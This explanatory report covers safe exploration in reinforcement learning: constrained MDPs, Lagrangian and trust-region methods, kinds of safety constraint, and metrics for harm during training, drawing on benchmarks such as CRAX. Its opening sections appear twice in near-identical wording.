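# Unsolved problems in safe exploration for reinforcement learning

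## What it means for a learner to be safe while it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program has to try actions before it can tell good ones from bad ones, and on a physical machine, such as a walking robot, a bad action can break the machine or hurt somebody. Safe exploration is the problem of getting the program to learn while keeping every version of its behaviour it tries, including the clumsy early ones, within a limit on harm.

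### How a reinforcement learner works

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and uses its policy, a rule for choosing actions based on observations, to select the next action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets.

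Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most formulas multiply the reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. If the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent usually doesn't know these probabilities at first and has to act to learn them.

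An agent must sometimes explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the one with the highest estimated value. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) explains that if the agent always takes the action with the best record so far, a few unlucky early tries can leave the best action with a low estimate, and the agent then never returns to it. The most common exploration method is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it draws one at random from the full set of actions. Each of the other actions therefore has probability ε divided by the number of actions, as in the formula in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Another method is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent starts with very high estimates for untried actions, always picks the action with the highest estimate,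 and abandons an action only after strong evidence against it.

### Why ordinary exploration is dangerous

The usual reference for the safety problem is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from machine learning systems. The paper gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens.

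"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes unsafe exploration as a different kind of failure from a badly written objective. The designer of a cleaning robot may have specified exactly the right goal, including a large penalty for electrocution, and the robot will still do the wrong thing if it knows too little about outlets. A better reward function doesn't help, at least until after the first accident.

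Exploration means taking actions whose consequences the agent doesn't yet understand. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a lost game, but a physical agent can destroy itself or end up in a state it can't get out of. Amodei and colleagues observed that neither epsilon-greedy exploration nor R-max, an algorithm that assigns high value to unexplored actions, has any mechanism for avoiding such outcomes. They also thought that more sophisticated exploration could be more dangerous. A random action is often harmless because the next action undoes it, whereas an agent that pursues one exploratory plan for a long time can get far into a dangerous situation.

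An agent that repeatedly passes the same junction has four actions there, one of which leads into a trap with no exit. It already favours one of the three harmless actions but acts at random 10% of the time, so on each visit it enters the trap with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The probability that it falls in within 100 visits is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.92. Cutting the random share to 1% lowers this to 0.22, but over 1,000 visits it climbs back to 0.92, so exploring less mostly postpones the accident. An optimistic agent does even worse. If one disappointing try is enough to lower its estimate of each harmless action, it enters the trap by its fourth visit at the latest, because it rates untried actions highly.

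When the random choices are switched off at the end of training, the epsilon-greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value and never enters the trap. Anyone who inspected only this final policy would call it perfectly safe, even though an agent had about a one-in-twelve chance of surviving the 100 visits during training.

Mistakes made while learning in a simulator don't matter, because the engineer can reset the program. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) say that an agent does not need safe exploration if it does all its learning in a high-fidelity simulator. They add that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars, so some of the learning has to happen on the real system.

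Engineers often deal with the danger by hard-coding responses to it. A learning helicopter, for example, can be programmed to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that it would extend to an agent running a power grid. Their alternatives included learning about danger in simulation first, starting from human demonstrations, asking a person before risky actions, and letting the agent explore freely only where it could recover from even its worst action. A quadcopter high above the ground has time to be rescued, and it may also dive if a trusted policy can still pull it out. Much of the later research develops these suggestions.

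### A budget for harm

To turn "avoid harm" into mathematics, most researchers use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a second number to each step, the cost *c*, which records harm or the breaking of a rule, and it adds a budget *d* for the total. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

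Here π is a policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average total cost within budget. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget.

For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests several algorithms on simulated robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the running tasks, each step on which the robot exceeds a speed limit has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average total of 25 per episode, without discounting. A policy is therefore acceptable if it speeds on an average of 25 steps per episode, but not 26.

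If harm is only subtracted from the reward as a fixed penalty, enough reward can outweigh any amount of it. A separate cost with its own budget limits harm regardless of how much reward is available. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this explicit separation stops an agent from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour.

The standard way of solving a CMDP brings a price back in, though, and the way it sets the price has consequences for safety during learning. Lagrangian methods train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, where the multiplier λ is the current price of harm, and they adjust λ as they go. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the update as

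$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\alpha\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

with α a small step size. Say the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and an early policy has an average cost of 60. Then λ rises by 0.35, the next policy treats harm as somewhat more expensive, and so on until cost settles near the budget. The price goes up only after a policy has overspent. A method of this kind may well arrive at a compliant policy, but unless its starting price happens to be high enough, it gets there through policies that broke the limit. Even the arrival is uncertain in practice. Tetteh and Fleming point out that when neural networks represent the policy, the procedure no longer guarantees that the final average meets the budget.

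### A safe final policy and a safe process of learning

Let π₁, π₂, …, π_N be the policies that the agent runs in episodes 1 to N. Safe reinforcement learning, in the narrower sense of the term, asks only that the last of them satisfy the constraint:

$$J_c(\pi_N)\le d.$$

Safe exploration asks it of every one:

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for all } n=1,\dots,N.$$

Yang and colleagues call this the essential difference between the two problems. Suppose two agents each learn for 1,000 episodes under a budget of 25 per episode and finish with the same policy, whose average cost is 20, so they do equally well by the first formula. One agent stayed at or below 25 throughout. The other started at 200 and came down in a straight line, for a total cost of about 110,000, when the budget allowed 25,000.

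Wendl and colleagues pair the second formula with a measure of lost reward, the regret

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^{*})-J_r(\pi_n)\big),$$

where π* is the best policy that respects the budget. The agent should keep regret small, but some regret is unavoidable, since nobody performs at their best while still learning. The constraint gets no such allowance.

Researchers use the terms "safe reinforcement learning" and "safe exploration" loosely enough to mislead readers. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during both training and deployment, which would make it nearly the same as safe exploration. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes budget-based methods, which guarantee safety only once learning has converged, from safe exploration, which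 means respecting the limits at every step from the start. This distinction is similar in spirit to the one in this report's formulas.

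## What it means for a learner to be safe while it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program has to try actions before it can tell good ones from bad ones, and on a physical machine such as a walking robot, a bad action can break the machine or hurt somebody. Safe exploration is the problem of getting the program to learn while keeping every version of its behaviour, including the clumsy early ones, within a limit on harm.

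### How a reinforcement learner works

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action based on what it observes. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets.

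*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. If the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent usually does not know these probabilities at first and has to act to learn them.

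A reinforcement learning agent must sometimes explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the one with the highest estimated value. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) explains that if the agent always took the action with the best record so far, a few unlucky early tries could leave the best action with a poor estimate, and the agent would never return to it. Under the common epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it draws one at random from all the actions. Each action other than the one with the highest estimate therefore has probability ε divided by the number of actions (*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Another method, optimism in the face of uncertainty, gives untried actions very high initial estimates. The agent always picks the action with the highest estimate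 and abandons an action only after strong evidence against it.

### Why ordinary exploration is dangerous

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the classic statement of the safety problem. It lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from machine learning systems. Its example is an imaginary cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

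"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classed unsafe exploration as a different kind of failure from a badly written objective. The designer may have specified the right goal, with a large penalty for electrocution, and a robot will still do the wrong thing if it knows too little about electrical outlets. A better reward function doesn't fix that lack of knowledge, at least not before the first accident.

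An agent explores by taking actions whose consequences it doesn't yet understand. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a lost game, but a physical agent can destroy itself or get stuck in a state it cannot leave. Amodei and colleagues observed that neither epsilon-greedy exploration nor R-max, an algorithm that assumes unexplored actions yield high rewards, is designed to avoid such outcomes. They also thought that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows a bad exploratory plan for a long time can do more damage than one that acts at random.

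In a simple example, an agent repeatedly passes a junction where it has four actions, one of which leads into a trap with no exit. It already favours one of the three harmless actions but acts at random 10% of the time, so it enters the trap with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 on each visit. Over 100 visits, the probability that it falls in is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.92. Cutting the random share to 1% mostly postpones the accident, since the probability drops to 0.22 over 100 visits but climbs back to 0.92 over 1,000. An optimistic agent does worse because it assumes that actions it has not tried are good. If one disappointing try is enough to lower its estimate of each harmless action, it enters the trap by its fourth visit at the latest.

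If the random choices are switched off at the end of training, the epsilon-greedy agent's final policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value and never enters the trap. Anyone who inspected only that policy would call it perfectly safe, although an agent had about one chance in twelve of surviving the 100 visits during training.

Safety during learning doesn't matter in a simulator, because the engineer can reset the program. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) say in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent that learns entirely in a virtual environment doesn't need safe exploration. They add that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars, so some of the learning has to happen on the real system.

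Engineers often handle the dangers of exploration by hand-coding exceptions to the learned policy. For example, a learning helicopter can have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and gains height whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that it would extend to an agent running a power grid. Their alternatives included learning about danger in simulation first, starting from human demonstrations, asking a person before risky actions, and letting the agent explore freely only where it could recover from even its worst action. A quadcopter could explore freely high above the ground, where there is time to rescue it, and could also dive as long as a trusted policy could still pull it out.

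### A budget for harm

To turn "avoid harm" into mathematics, most researchers use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a second number to each step, the cost *c*, which records harm or the breaking of a rule, and it adds a budget *d* for the total. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

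Here π is a policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average total cost within budget. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), for example, tested several algorithms on simulated robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the running tasks, each step on which the robot exceeds a speed limit adds 1 to the episode's undiscounted cost, and the budget is 25. A policy is therefore acceptable if it exceeds the speed limit on an average of at most 25 steps per episode.

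If harm is treated as a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward, enough reward can offset any amount of harm. A separate cost has its own budget, which stays the same however much reward is available. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this explicit separation stops an agent from reaching high performance through harmful behaviour.

A popular way of solving a CMDP brings a price back in, though, and the way it sets the price matters for safety during learning. Lagrangian methods train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, where the multiplier λ is the current price of harm, and they adjust λ as they go. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the update as

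$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\alpha\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

with α a small step size. Say the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and an early policy has an average cost of 60. Then λ rises by 0.35, the next policy treats harm as somewhat more expensive, and so on until cost settles near the budget. The price goes up only after a policy has overspent. Unless the starting price happens to be high enough, a method of this kind reaches a compliant policy by way of policies that broke the limit. Even the arrival is uncertain in practice. Tetteh and Fleming point out that with neural networks the procedure does not guarantee that the average cost meets the budget.

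### A safe final policy and a safe process of learning

Let π₁, π₂, …, π_N be the policies that the agent runs in episodes 1 to N. Safe reinforcement learning, in the narrower sense of the term, asks only that the last of them satisfy the constraint:

$$J_c(\pi_N)\le d.$$

Safe exploration asks it of every one:

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for all } n=1,\dots,N.$$

Yang and colleagues call this the essential difference between the two problems. Suppose two agents each learn for 1,000 episodes under a budget of 25 per episode and finish with the same policy, whose average cost is 20. They do equally well by the first formula. But one agent stayed at or below 25 throughout, while the other started at 200 and fell linearly to 20, for a total cost of about 110,000 against a total budget of 25,000.

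Wendl and colleagues pair the second formula with a measure of lost reward, the regret

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^{*})-J_r(\pi_n)\big),$$

where π* is the best policy that respects the budget. They tolerate some regret, since an agent that is still learning cannot yet perform at its best. They make no such allowance for the cost constraint.

Researchers use the terms "safe reinforcement learning" and "safe exploration" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during both training and deployment, which would make it nearly the same as safe exploration. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They write that the budget-based methods of machine learning guarantee safety only once learning has converged,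 while safe exploration means respecting the limits at every step from the start.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can be called "safe" without any guarantee that it will be safe during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates which algorithms have a theoretical guarantee of safety and when it applies. Under the expected-cost constraint, it lists 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment. Twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one that applies after convergence, and one has a guarantee that covers training.

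The safety requirement applies to every policy, including the first, π₁, so the agent must be safe before it has collected any data. Yang and colleagues think safe exploration is almost impossible in a completely unknown environment, because the agent could learn which moves are unsafe only by making them. Every guarantee therefore rests on assumptions about what the designers know in advance. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy that is already safe, random disturbances of a known kind, and known bounds on how sharply the environment's response can change between similar situations. Under these assumptions, they prove that each episode meets the budget with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the designer picks.

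A safety guarantee that holds with high probability can weaken as the run gets longer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, all the policies the algorithm runs satisfy the constraints, both those it is trying to improve and those it runs only to gather data. Here T is the number of rounds of learning, so for 95% confidence over 1,000 rounds, δ has to be 0.00005.

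### Four strengths of constraint

So far "safe" has meant an average total cost within budget. That is only one possible meaning, and Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven. Four of them are enough to show the range:

- a limit on the expected total cost of an episode, as in the CMDP above;
- a limit on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode;
- a limit on the expected cost at each single step;
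- a limit on the actual cost at each step, which the agent must respect with probability 1, so that no violation ever occurs.

Two invented policies show how much these definitions of safety can differ. The steady policy incurs a cost of 1 on 25 steps of every episode, for a total of 25. The crashing policy incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the remaining one, all on a single step that is equally likely to be any of the episode's 1,000 steps. Both policies have a mean cost of 25 per episode. A step is "unsafe" here if it costs more than 1.

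| Constraint | Formula | Steady policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 25 | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_h c_h]\le 25$ | 25: passes | 25: passes |
| Probability of any unsafe step at most 5% | $P[\text{some } c_h>1]\le 0.05$ | 0: passes | 0.01: passes |
| Expected cost at each step at most 1 | $\mathbb{E}[c_h]\le 1$ for all $h$ | at most 1: passes | 0.025: passes |
| No step above 1, ever | $P[c_h\le 1]=1$ for all $h$ | passes | fails |

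Only the last constraint rules out the crashing policy. The third applies at every step, but it limits the average cost over episodes, and a rare crash at an unpredictable moment barely raises the average for any one step. If the crash always came at the same moment, say on landing, the expected cost of that step would be 25 and the policy would violate the constraint.

The probability limit ignores the size of the cost, so a crash that cost 2.5 million would pass as easily as one that cost 2,500. The limit also depends heavily on what the designer counts as unsafe. If the designer counts any cost above zero, the steady policy now fails with probability 1 while the crashing policy still passes, which is surely the wrong ranking for most machines.

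Averages can mislead in this way in real experiments too. Tetteh and Fleming ran finished policies from an algorithm called CPO on a simulated navigation task and found a mean cost of 19, under the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

The strictest form seems right for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm's torque limit, where a single excess can ruin the hardware, and the minimum distance between a self-driving car and its surroundings. Proofs that cover training are also much more common for this form. In the table by Wachi and colleagues, seven of the eight algorithms for the fourth constraint have one. But Magliano and colleagues note that control-based methods with step-by-step guarantees usually need accurate models of the machine or hand-crafted safety functions, and can explore too cautiously. In some systems, certainty is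 also impossible. If random disturbances follow a bell curve, as Wendl and colleagues assume in their analysis, a disturbance of any size has some tiny probability, so no policy can rule out every violation that a large enough one would cause.

A designer must choose both a constraint and which policies have to satisfy it, and can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose an agent learns for 1,000 episodes and every policy it runs has the cost profile of the crashing policy. Each policy has an expected cost of 25, so the agent meets the formal definition of safe exploration in a CMDP throughout. It will also crash about ten times, and its probability of never crashing is about 0.00004. If a crash is irreparable, meaning that no later good behaviour can make up for it, a single crash is enough to make the learning process unsafe.

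### Three questions that the definitions leave open

Although π₁ must be safe on the physical robot, the evidence for its safety often comes from a simulator that responds somewhat differently to the same action. A guarantee that holds in simulation may therefore fail on the robot. Wendl and colleagues handle this by assuming a known bound on the difference, which someone has to supply. Domain randomization, which means training across many simulators with varied physical parameters, is more common. Magliano and colleagues warn that it may not be enough for safety-critical uses and that it lacks sound theoretical guarantees.

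It is unclear how a learner can avoid hazards that nobody has described to it. The constraint adds up only what the cost function records, so a harm that the designers left out counts as zero, and a policy can cause it in every episode and stay within budget. Letting the agent learn the costs from experience doesn't obviously help, because without some other source of warning, it has to have an accident before it has any data about the hazard.

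Safety during learning is hard to measure. The definition uses the expected cost of each policy in the sequence, but a learner may run a policy for only an episode or two before changing it. A few episodes can hardly distinguish the crashing policy from a harmless one, since the crashing policy has a 37% chance of getting through even 100 episodes without a crash. The metrics in current benchmarks don't help much, because according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), they either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it.

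## Measuring safety during learning

Researchers usually judge a safe reinforcement learning algorithm by its final policy. They run this policy for a fixed number of episodes, average its reward and cost, and call it safe if the average cost is within the budget. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), which introduces a fast simulated benchmark of the same name, trains each algorithm for 500 million steps and then runs its final policy for 128 episodes. A policy counts as safe if its mean cost is below 25, and the algorithm whose safe policy earns the highest reward ranks first on the task.

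Evaluating the finished policy is sensible for someone who will only use that policy, but it leaves out everything that happened during training.

A small difference in cost can also decide whether an algorithm passes, because algorithms that work well tend to use nearly the whole budget. On the easiest version of CRAX's Point Goal navigation task, the algorithm PPOLag passes with a mean cost of 24.9, while P3O fails with 25.2. Both earn a reward of about 34, and someone watching the two robots probably could not tell which one had passed.

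### Why the standard algorithms overspend early

PPOLag is a Lagrangian method built on the common learning algorithm PPO. In CRAX, its penalty weight for harm starts at zero, so its first policies have no incentive to avoid harm. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a later problem in which the weight lags behind. The agent behaves unsafely while the weight is low, and by the time the weight has caught up it is often too high, so the agent becomes overcautious and harm swings above and below the allowed limit.

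Starting with a higher Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety penalty, would reduce the early harm. But when Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value for PPOLag, high values often led to overly conservative policies, while low ones could lead to long periods above the safety limit. Researchers have little reason to start high if their algorithm will be judged on its final policy.

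Trust-region methods work differently. The best known is constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, which predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it. From the current policy π_k, the algorithm looks for a nearby policy π that earns more reward and satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d.$$

The first term is the current policy's expected cost, and the second is the predicted change in that cost. In the second term, $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy from the start. The average is over the states that the new policy would visit, written $d_\pi$.

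The new policy hasn't run yet, so the algorithm must estimate this average from data that the old policy collected. The estimate is reliable only when the two policies are similar, so the method takes small steps. But small steps are a problem at the start of training. If the initial policy has an expected cost of 200, there may be no nearby policy with a cost of 25, and the agent has to go through a series of policies that all break the limit.

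Estimation errors can keep CPO over its cost limit even late in training. Belouadah and colleagues ran it for 10 million steps on simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Over the last fifth of training, its typical cost was 33 on CarButton, in which a car has to reach buttons, and between 26 and 29 on three other tasks.

### Adding up cost over the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to measure how well agents respect safety limits during training. Three simulated robots, Point, Car and Doggo, navigate through clutter and incur a cost when they run into it. *Safety Gym* reported learning curves and proposed the average cost over training as an additional measure for comparing algorithms. It also found that Lagrangian methods did better than CPO, which contradicted an earlier result.

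OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The designers raise the fine until collisions are rare enough. The final collision rate excludes the crashes that happened while they were looking for the right fine, but the average rate over training includes them.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* defines this number, the cost rate, as the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. It is easy to compute, but low costs later in training can offset high costs earlier. For example, if an agent has a cost of 75 per episode for the first fifth of training and 10 afterwards, its average cost is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 10 = 23 per episode. This is under the budget of 25, although the agent spent a fifth of its training at three times that limit.

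Tomilin and colleagues avoid this by counting only the excess. Their measure, cumulative violation, is

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after *t* steps of training, *d* is the budget, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0 means that the average cost never rose above the budget. A value of 1 means that, averaged over training, the excess was as large as the budget itself.

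Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an agent has a cost of 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards. The agent passes the final test, but it exceeded the limit by 50 for a fifth of training, so its cumulative violation is 0.2 × 50 / 25 = 0.4. The result would still be 0.4 if its later cost had been 10, because costs below the limit don't offset earlier violations.

But cumulative violation is a proportion, so it doesn't measure total harm. If the same agent trained for twice as long and stayed at 20, its score would fall to 0.2 without undoing any of the damage. At 1,000 steps per episode, the 500 million steps of a CRAX run make 500,000 episodes, so a score of 0.4 means 5 million units of excess cost. An algorithm that learned the same task in 2,000 episodes with the same score would have caused 20,000 units. Anyone who has to pay for repairs should therefore ask for the total excess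 cost as well as the score.

The formula also uses average costs, so it can't detect rare disasters that leave the average within budget. The crashing policy from the previous section averages exactly 25, so an agent that followed it throughout training would have an expected excess of zero.

### Results from CRAX

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In some, a robot steers around hazards, and in others it must move forward under a restriction, such as a low ceiling or a ban on putting certain feet on the floor. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven cost-aware algorithms, plus ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds. They reported cumulative violation for four of the seven cost-aware algorithms, on the easiest level.

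Their clearest example is Humanoid Velocity, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it goes faster than 1.41 metres per second. Ordinary PPO finishes with a cost of 1,153 per episode. PPOPID, in the table below, is a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier. P3O raises a penalty on cost while the policy exceeds its cost limit, and FOCOPS is a simpler method related to CPO.

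| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost (budget 25) | Over budget during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | yes, with an average excess larger than the budget |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | no |

All four pass the final test, but only FOCOPS stayed within the budget during training, and it barely learned to move. Two of the seven algorithms fail even the final test. CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost, finishes at 29.0, and PPOSauté, which adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, finishes at 480.5.

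Across all tasks and levels, P3O has the most wins under the usual grading, 8 out of 24. It also has the highest cumulative violation of the four algorithms on every task but one. PPOLag and PPOPID have similar final scores on many tasks, but wherever either exceeds the safety limit during training, PPOPID exceeds it by less. Someone choosing an algorithm for a physical robot would want to know about these differences in violations, which the final scores don't show.

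An algorithm can score zero because the budget is loose. On the easiest versions of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, none of the four algorithms ever goes over budget, but even ordinary PPO finishes within it, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0. These versions therefore don't test safety.

It is unclear whether the violation scores describe the agent's exploratory behaviour or separate test runs. Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation in terms of "evaluated" cost, which suggests tests, but they also write that their reported rewards and costs come from training episodes, logged every million steps. That can't be true of all the reported results, since the final scores come from the 128 test episodes.

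The difference matters because a tester can switch off the randomness that an exploring agent adds to its actions, which hides accidents like the one in the earlier trap example. Scores from training episodes measure the harm that exploration caused, while scores from tests without the randomness measure how each intermediate policy would have behaved had the agent stopped exploring. The actual harm during training could well be worse than those test scores indicate.

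Violations during training also depend on the simulation software. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPOLag on closely matched versions of a running task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark. Both runs ended with similar rewards and costs around 25, but the agent in CRAX overshot the cost budget less during training. The two versions differ in how they simulate contact with the ground and in details of the learning algorithm. A violation score from a simulator is therefore a rough guide to how the same algorithm would behave on a real machine.

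### How often, how much and for how long

Cumulative violation combines the size of the excess with its duration, while other measures separate them. Belouadah and colleagues divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and call an epoch unsafe if its average episode cost exceeds the budget. Their violation frequency is the share of epochs that are unsafe. Their time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the budget.

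They compute violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which means after epoch 150 in a 500-epoch run. The agent with a cost of 75 for the first fifth of training is back within the budget by epoch 100, so its violation frequency is zero. The late window makes sense for studying whether an algorithm oscillates around the limit once it has roughly learned the task, which is the problem their algorithm, CSPO, is meant to fix. But as a measure of safe exploration, it leaves out the worst part of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* instead scores each third of training separately, because agents are expected to explore most at the beginning.

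Counting violations and timing recoveries can give different rankings. These are the results of Belouadah and colleagues on CarButton, as means over the random seeds with standard deviations:

| Algorithm | Epochs over budget | Epochs needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 107.6 ± 13.5 | 12.3 ± 2.3 |
| CSPO | 116.3 ± 11.7 | 4.5 ± 0.3 |
| APPO | 141.8 ± 19.1 | 5.0 ± 0.6 |
| CUP | 160.5 ± 10.1 | 10.4 ± 5.6 |
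| FOCOPS | 209.5 ± 36.2 | 11.4 ± 2.0 |
| PPOLag | 214.2 ± 28.0 | 11.8 ± 3.5 |

CPPOPID, which CRAX calls PPOPID, has the fewest epochs over budget and the slowest recovery. Dividing one column by the other suggests that CPPOPID went over budget about nine times, for long spells, while CSPO did so around 26 times, for short ones. Which is worse depends on the machine. Long spells are worse for a motor that slowly overheats, but many short spells could do more damage if every entry into a forbidden zone risks a collision. CPPOPID also fails the final test because it finished with a cost of 32.7.

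How often an agent breaks the limit and by how much can come apart too. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using the record of their own recent episodes, while the weights of the neural network stay fixed. This isn't training in the usual sense, but the authors ask for the expected cost of every episode to stay within the budget, which is the same demand as in safe exploration. They split the average excess per episode into two factors:

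$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,G_c-B)]=P(G_c>B)\;\mathbb{E}[G_c-B\mid G_c>B],$$

where $G_c$ is the cost of an episode and *B* is its budget. The first factor is the violation rate, and the second is the average excess in the episodes that go over.

The researchers compared an existing method, Safe AD, with their own, A-Lag, which adjusts its penalty for unsafe behavior between episodes. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit that the agent has to discover.

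| Task | Algorithm | Share of episodes over budget | Average excess when over | Average excess per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 0.356 | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 0.184 | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 0.123 | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 0.158 | about 13 | about 2.0 |

On Ant, A-Lag breaks the limit about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the average excess is the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag breaks the limit more often than Safe AD but has a lower average excess and a lower mean cost. Earlier work on these agents usually used a low mean cost as evidence of safety. Kwon and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both the violation rate and the excess, which seems right.

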